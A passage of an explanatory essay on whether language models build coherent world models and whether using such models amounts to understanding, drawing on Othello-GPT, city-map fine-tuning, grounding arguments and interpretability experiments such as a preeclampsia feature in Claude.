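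*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) gives the clearest example of a model that has a good world map but doesn't always apply what it learns in fine-tuning to other tasks. Park trained a transformer on seven kinds of question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The model never saw coordinates, but the cities formed a recognisable world map in its activations. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the model on a single kind of question about them. Fine-tuning on angles also enabled the model to answer other kinds of question about the new cities, but fine-tuning on distances enabled it to answer only distance questions about them.

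When the fine-tuning data included distance questions, the model stored the new cities away from its existing map in its activations. A probe trained on the old cities located the new ones with errors nearly ten times as large as when the data had no distance questions. A model that had the invented cities in its original training data placed them as accurately as any others, so their location in the Atlantic was not the problem. Whether the model extended its map depended on the fine-tuning task.

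These results make a failed fine-tuning test weaker evidence that a model lacks a world model. The test measures a model together with a training procedure, and Vafa and colleagues define it as a test of a learning algorithm. Someone who plans to fine-tune a model on a small scientific dataset needs that measurement, because they can't use information that the procedure ignores or destroys. Anyone who wants to know what the model contained before fine-tuning also has to examine it unchanged, with probes and interventions.

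A better world model can help a model with later tasks. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) describes transformers that first learned to predict the state of a Rubik's cube after random moves and then learned to solve it. A better world model of the cube can improve their performance after a further round of training by trial and error. The orbit model had no such preparation. Its training rewarded only accurate positions, and an ellipse is enough to predict those.

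## Would a world model that is coherent and used amount to understanding?

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng wrote that language models do, to some extent, understand the world, and he called the work on Othello-GPT a compelling demonstration that they build world models. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *Beyond World Models*, collect statements like Ng's in order to dispute them. Written out as premises, the argument behind them is:

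1. The model has internal states that mirror the states of a domain.
2. It uses these states to produce its output.
3. These states are coherent enough.
4. Understanding a domain consists in having such states and using them.
5. Therefore the model understands the domain.

Experiments can test the first three premises, one domain at a time. The Othello network trained on random games satisfies them very well. The taxi models trained on shortest routes don't, because they have no reliable map. The case of Llama-2's world map is unclear because the edits so far don't show that the model uses coordinates rather than just labels such as "in Europe".

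No probe or edit can test the fourth premise, which defines understanding. We can only ask whether its implications for particular cases are sensible. We also need to be careful with the word "mirror" in the first premise, because two things can match without either being about the other.

### When a matching structure represents something

Structural correspondences are easy to find. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a frog. The distances between patterns of activity in its brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, but the frog doesn't represent asteroids. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related point that networks can have similar internal geometries without responding to the same property of their inputs.

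Shea (2014), in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation*, argues that a structural match helps to fix what something represents only if the system uses the match. A standard example is the rat's "place cells", neurons that are each most active in one part of the rat's surroundings. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together. On several theories of how rats plan routes, the brain runs through the links between these cells in advance to find the shortest way to a goal, so the match between the links and the surroundings would help the rat get there. If the colours of the rat's neurons also matched something in the world, that match would not help, because nothing in the brain responds to the colour of a neuron.

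Williams applies this idea to language models by asking whether later processing responds to the internal structure, and whether the model succeeds at its task because that structure matches the world. Both seem to be true for Othello. Editing the model's internal board changes its moves, and a board that didn't match the game would produce illegal ones. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that their taxi model also meets both conditions.

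It is harder to show that the match between a model's internal structure and the world matters in models trained on general text, because word statistics also match the world, for colours as well as for maps. If a model arranges its colour words roughly as the colours are arranged, the resemblance could be a side effect of those statistics. Williams proposes a test using cases where the statistics and the facts differ. For example, texts may well mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Researchers could adjust the activations in one layer to fit the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, then adjust them to fit the word statistics instead, and see which change improves the output more.

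A 2023 experiment by Chen and colleagues gave partial evidence that language models use an internal map. In two older models, they pushed the activations for city names away from the coordinates that a probe expected. The models became much worse at naming the cities' countries, and pushing the activations towards the right coordinates helped a little. But Chen and colleagues didn't compare coordinates with any other structure, so the harmful edits may have only disrupted information about each city's country.

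The test also requires deciding what counts as better output. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about the capital but right about what people write. To decide this, Williams follows Shea in looking at which successes shaped the system. Frogs snap at small, dark, flying things, but the habit persists because those things have usually been flies, so a frog that catches something else has failed. Next-token training rewards likely text whether or not it is true, while further training on human ratings rewards answers that people judge to be accurate. Williams concludes that this further training strengthens the case that a chatbot's states are about the real world. A model without it might still represent the facts because doing so helps it predict what people will write.

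### Can text connect a model to the world?

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can learn the form of language but not its meaning. They imagined two English speakers on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers in place of one speaker. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has had no way to connect the word to actual coconuts.

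Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reply with a thought experiment. Scientists fit millions of people with an implant that records everything they see, hear and do, and train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording. The network's data include the sight and feel of coconuts, but like the octopus, it has only records that other people produced. The two differ in degree, in how much information about the world their records carry. Text also carries some, because people who live in the world write it. We also know about quarks and ancient cities mainly through what others have written.

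Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state is about something when it carries information about that thing and evolution or training selected it for doing so. The history of selection is meant to explain how a state can be mistaken. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be wrong about it, whereas a neuron that evolution selected to detect edges can be wrong about an edge. In a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they say that fine-tuning for factual accuracy provides such a history, and that training only to predict text may sometimes do so. Their most plausible example of text prediction doing this is board games, because training favours states that track the board.

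Internal evidence helps here because Bender and Koller describe their octopus as detecting patterns but don't specify whether it has worked out anything about what produces them. If it had listened to people calling out Othello moves, it could have formed a representation of the board, as Othello-GPT did, and used that representation to choose its replies.

Even a coherent world model that the system uses would represent only structure. Nothing inside Othello-GPT distinguishes discs on a wooden board from coins on a tiled floor. That hardly matters for Othello, since people who play it with coins are still playing Othello. It does matter for coconuts, because someone could know how the word relates to "palm", "milk" and "husk" without being able to pick out a coconut. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that relations among representations aren't enough, because many different networks of relations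 could be internally consistent. Something has to tie the network to our world, and they think causal links running through human writers can do this.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 conference paper, accepts the same kind of theory but reaches a less favourable conclusion. It argues that the states of a model trained only to predict text represent statistics about which words occur together. Fine-tuning on human ratings then redirects those states towards human beliefs, which the ratings express. If most raters held the same false belief, training would favour a state that tracked that belief. Games of random legal moves avoid this problem because the program that generates them follows the rules, so nobody's opinion about the board affects which moves appear.

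Cojocariu (2026) raises a more radical objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, arguing that any account of grounding only produces more language, whereas grounding, if it is real, is not a relation within language. This argument seems to prove too much, since a theory of digestion also consists of words but can still describe a process that doesn't. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim that certain causal and historical relations connect a model to the world, and their account can describe those relations without creating them.

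*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that history-based theories have an awkward consequence for systems with the right internal organisation but not the right past. Two networks could have identical weights, one from training on Othello games and the other by an extraordinary accident. Every probe, edit and coherence test would give the same result on both, but on these theories only the trained one would represent a board. If these theories are right, evidence about activations can't settle what a model represents without evidence about its training. One advantage of small models is that their training is fully known.

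Even if a model's states are about the world, it doesn't follow that the model understands anything, as Coelho Mollo and Millière emphasise.

### Is using a coherent model enough?

Gupta and Pruthi dispute the claim that a coherent world model that is used amounts to understanding. Their main example is a computer made of dominoes, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter imagined. The dominoes stand up again shortly after they fall, so chains of them can carry signals and test whether a number is prime. To test 641, someone places 641 dominoes in an input row and tips the first. One chain falls if the machine finds a divisor, and another falls if it finds none.

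A model could track every domino and predict every fall. If asked why the divisor chain never fell, its answer could be that the neighbouring dominoes never fell either. That is true, but it leaves out the explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

One could reply that the model should also have a state for "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because its defenders can meet any counterexample by adding another state. The defenders would then be putting into the states the understanding they claim to explain.

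That complaint is fair against a philosopher who adds states at will, but researchers can check whether a network has a particular state. They could look for a state that represents divisibility and edit it so that the network treats 641 as divisible by 3. If the network then predicted that the divisor chain would fall, it would have the state and use it. If the prediction didn't change, the theory would have failed in this case.

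General language models do seem to have states at this more abstract level. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and asked it to name one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The symptoms had activated a representation of preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the prompt never mentioned, and this representation led to the answer. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile system that it had also represented. The representation of preeclampsia connects the symptoms much as primality explains the dominoes.

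Gupta and Pruthi's other two cases are harder to answer. The mathematician Henri Poincaré observed that most people who check a proof also want to know why its steps come in that order. Many mathematicians can verify Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that certain primes are sums of two squares, but struggle to understand it. Someone can also picture Niels Bohr's atom, with electrons that jump between fixed orbits, without knowing that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms emit light only at specific frequencies. In both cases the person has an accurate model but doesn't understand the reasons behind it.

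The Othello network trained on random games represents the board and follows the rules, but its training games contained no attempts to win, so nothing taught it why a player would prefer one legal move to another. It seems reasonable to say that it understands which moves are legal, but an overstatement to say that it understands Othello.

### Three kinds of understanding, and a climate model

Beckmann and Queloz avoid a single verdict by asking for different evidence for each of their three kinds of understanding.

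| Kind of understanding | What a model needs | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | One internal feature that unites different descriptions of the same thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet |
| State of the world | Links between features that match the facts, and that the model may update as the facts change | Othello-GPT |
| Principled | A compact procedure that covers cases outside the training data | A small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo 113 |

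The bridge feature responded to descriptions in several languages and to pictures, and it reached its highest activity only when the bridge was present. When researchers raised the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model to describe its own appearance, the model replied that it was the bridge. The addition network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get new ones right because it had built a general procedure. It then discarded much of what it had memorised.

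Beckmann and Queloz consider an objection based on climate models. A suitable program can locate jet streams (narrow bands of fast wind) in a climate model's simulation of the atmosphere, even if no variable stands for them, but nobody concludes that the model understands jet streams. According to the objection, finding the board in Othello-GPT with a probe likewise doesn't show that Othello-GPT understands the board.

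They reply that the board has a simple linear format, that its internal layout resembles the real grid, and that it affects the moves. These replies show that the board isn't just a product of a clever probe, but they don't clearly separate this case from that of a climate model. A climate model also stores its winds on a grid, and moving a band of fast wind would change the simulated weather in ways that physics predicts. Its representation of the atmosphere is fairly accurate and is used at every step, so by the fourth premise it understands the weather.

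Some people may accept that a climate model understands the climate, in a thin sense of "understand". Others could point out that programmers built the physics into the climate model, while Othello-GPT learned its model of the board from examples. That difference affects who deserves the credit, but most people would not think a climate model understood any better if it had learned the same equations from data.

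A more important difference between a climate model and a weather forecaster is that the forecaster can use the same knowledge for many purposes. A forecaster who knows where the jet stream is can also say whether a flight from New York to London will be early, explain a cold week, or spot an error in someone else's map. The climate model can only calculate the next state of the air. The philosophical accounts of understanding that Queloz and Beckmann list variously emphasise knowing what would happen if a cause changed, succeeding in unfamiliar cases, giving coherent answers, or seeing many cases as instances of one rule. Most of these abilities also involve using the same knowledge for different purposes.

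The fourth premise is therefore more plausible if it says that understanding a domain consists in having coherent states and being able to use them for many kinds of task. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answers to several kinds of question at once, which is the sort of evidence that would support this version.

This revised premise reverses the usual ranking of the evidence. Othello-GPT has the most coherent board representation but uses it for only one task, although the network that Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned could learn to count discs more easily after learning the game. General language models use their representations much more widely, but there is much weaker evidence that those representations are coherent.

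### Why one ability is poor evidence of another

In people, the abilities that make up understanding usually go together. We expect a student who explains a theorem well to apply it well too, and a student who can't explain it probably hasn't understood it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that such inferences are unsafe for language models, because a model often has several mechanisms of varying quality for the same task. They compare a model to a jury whose members change every day and leave notes for the next group, so that the jury reaches a verdict without any juror having grasped the whole case.

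Using logic puzzles, researchers found a mechanism in language models that handles the form of an argument correctly. But other mechanisms responded to how believable the statements were and outweighed it, so the models were less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "institutions" than an equally valid one about apples being fruit.

Queloz and Beckmann therefore require that a sound mechanism also be active in the right cases and control the output. A model that has a good map but rarely uses it would not meet this requirement. The taxi model trained on random walks would pass on most ordinary rides and fail on some long ones, so how well it understands Manhattan would depend on the ride. This description fits the evidence better than a yes-or-no answer, though people don't usually talk about understanding this way.

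It is also useful to people who have to decide when to rely on a model. Queloz and Beckmann imagine a doctor who consults one about a puzzling patient. She can't tell from a score of 95% on a medical test whether to trust this answer. She might look at the model's record on similar patients, but which patients are similar depends on the disease, which she doesn't yet know. If she could see that the answer came from a representation of the disease and its symptoms, she would have a better reason to trust it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that even people who dislike the word "understanding" will need to separate this kind of processing from shallower kinds, and will end up with the same distinction under another name.

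### Could internal models be the wrong place to look?

Everything so far assumes that understanding depends on what happens inside the system. *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) rejects this assumption, drawing on the philosophers Ludwig Wittgenstein and Robert Brandom, who locate meaning in shared practices. When a person makes a claim, other people can challenge it, ask for reasons, and hold the person to it. People use a language model's sentences in such exchanges, but only the people decide whether a sentence is correct, and only they are accountable for acting on it.

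Fenoglio says this depends on the model's position, not its abilities. A more capable model would be in the same position, and no behaviour could show otherwise. Fenoglio thinks no fact about an isolated system can give it a standing among speakers, so the same must hold for activations. Even a perfect internal map of Manhattan would not make a model's directions into claims it stands behind. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a standing.

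The view is consistent, and it describes something real about who is responsible for a chatbot's mistakes. It also makes internal evidence irrelevant by definition, so researchers cannot support or refute it by looking inside a model. Much of the disagreement with Beckmann and Queloz is therefore about which question to ask. Fenoglio treats whether models understand as secondary to where meaning arises in conversations between people and machines.

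The two approaches overlap when people assess a model's output. Fenoglio says that people determine whether an output counts as a reason or as evidence. They need grounds for doing so, and the doctor's case shows that these can include facts about the model's processing. An account based on practices can thus treat internal world models as evidence that people use when deciding what to accept.

### People's mental maps are distorted too

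It is unclear how coherent a world model must be to count as "coherent enough" in the third premise. The psychologist Barbara Tversky showed in the 1980s that people's memories of maps contain systematic errors. Most of the people she asked thought Philadelphia was north of Rome, although Rome is about two degrees further north. They seemed to remember Europe and the United States as lined up side by side. We don't conclude from this that they have no understanding of geography.

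But distortion is different from incoherence. Someone might remember every street in a town as straighter than it is and still know that two routes lead to the same square. That person's map would pass the compression test, which doesn't check whether places are drawn correctly. The errors about Rome show only that understanding doesn't require complete accuracy.

Tversky also proposed that people's knowledge of a place is often like a collage of remembered routes, landmarks and glimpses of maps, which need not fit together, rather than a single map. If she is right, a strict coherence requirement would imply that few people understand the layout of their own city. A model's failure on a compression test can't by itself show that it lacks understanding. Vafa and colleagues didn't give their tests to people, so we don't know how people would score.

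The obvious reply is that people can notice and repair their errors. A driver who finds a wall where they expected a street will stop and perhaps correct part of their mental map. Beckmann and Queloz similarly say that people can override their rules of thumb and look for simpler explanations that unify more facts. They regard this as part of what makes human understanding trustworthy.

Some of the networks also recover from errors, but in a more limited way. After a mistake, the taxi model trained on random walks usually corrects its estimate of the taxi's position, but not its map. Park's transformer did not fit the invented cities into its existing map when it learned about them from questions about distances. Neither network was designed to reflect on contradictions, though, and both have fixed weights once training ends.

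Language models that write out their reasoning are more likely to repair errors, because they can compare a conclusion with an earlier statement and try again. A fair test would give a model directions that contradict its internal map, then check whether it detects the contradiction and adjusts later answers about other routes. If only the immediate answer changed, the model would have corrected one statement without updating the rest of its map. People don't always pass such a test either, so it would measure a difference of degree between people and models.

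### What general models inherit from small ones

Most of the best evidence for the first three premises comes from networks trained on one game or one city. Beckmann and Queloz call Othello-GPT a "fruit fly" experiment and warn against assuming that a model that can track such a small, closed world can also track an open-ended, noisy one.

Othello-GPT shows that a transformer trained to predict the next token can learn more than shallow statistics. General language models are also transformers that learned mainly by predicting the next token, so one can no longer argue that this kind of training can't produce anything deeper. *Understanding Large Language Models* lists that argument among the common misconceptions about these systems. The methods used to study Othello-GPT also apply to general language models, including the lesson that probes need good controls and edits need specific predictions.

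A coherent Othello board in one network is weak evidence about whether another network has a coherent picture of kidney disease or of the plot of a novel. The training data differ, and so does how much training rewards keeping a complete state.

General models may also have an advantage that small ones can't show, since they can reuse one mechanism for many subjects. Queloz and Beckmann describe a group of only 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that handles both ordinary sums and questions about months, weekdays and hours. Asked which month comes eight months after June, the model treats June as 6 and computes 6 + 8 = 14. Later layers turn 14 into 2, for February. Researchers had expected a separate mechanism for each kind of cycle. If models reuse mechanisms this widely, what they learn about common subjects may help them with rare ones. Lupyan et al. suggest that models also get help from human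 languages, whose concepts already contain much of the causal structure that people have discovered.

Other evidence makes it harder to say what kind of world model a general language model has. Chen and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied cities) searched GPT-2 for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone, then repeated the search while discouraging reuse of connections they had already found. Over twenty searches, they found several such sets with little overlap, and no single connection was necessary. If a general model has several ways to answer questions about a subject, one may rest on a coherent representation while another is a shortcut, and we would learn nothing about one by testing the other.

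Most chatbots, unlike small game models, have also been fine-tuned on human judgements. On the accounts of Williams and of Coelho Mollo and Millière, this strengthens the claim that a chatbot's states are about the world and not just about text. It is not evidence that those states are coherent.

Anyone who claims that a general model understands some subject therefore has to support the premises again for that subject. The preeclampsia experiment shows what such evidence could look like. A state in the model stands for the disease, its links match real medical connections, and an edit changes the advice accordingly. But the experiment covered a single prompt, and Queloz and Beckmann take it to justify trust only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case.
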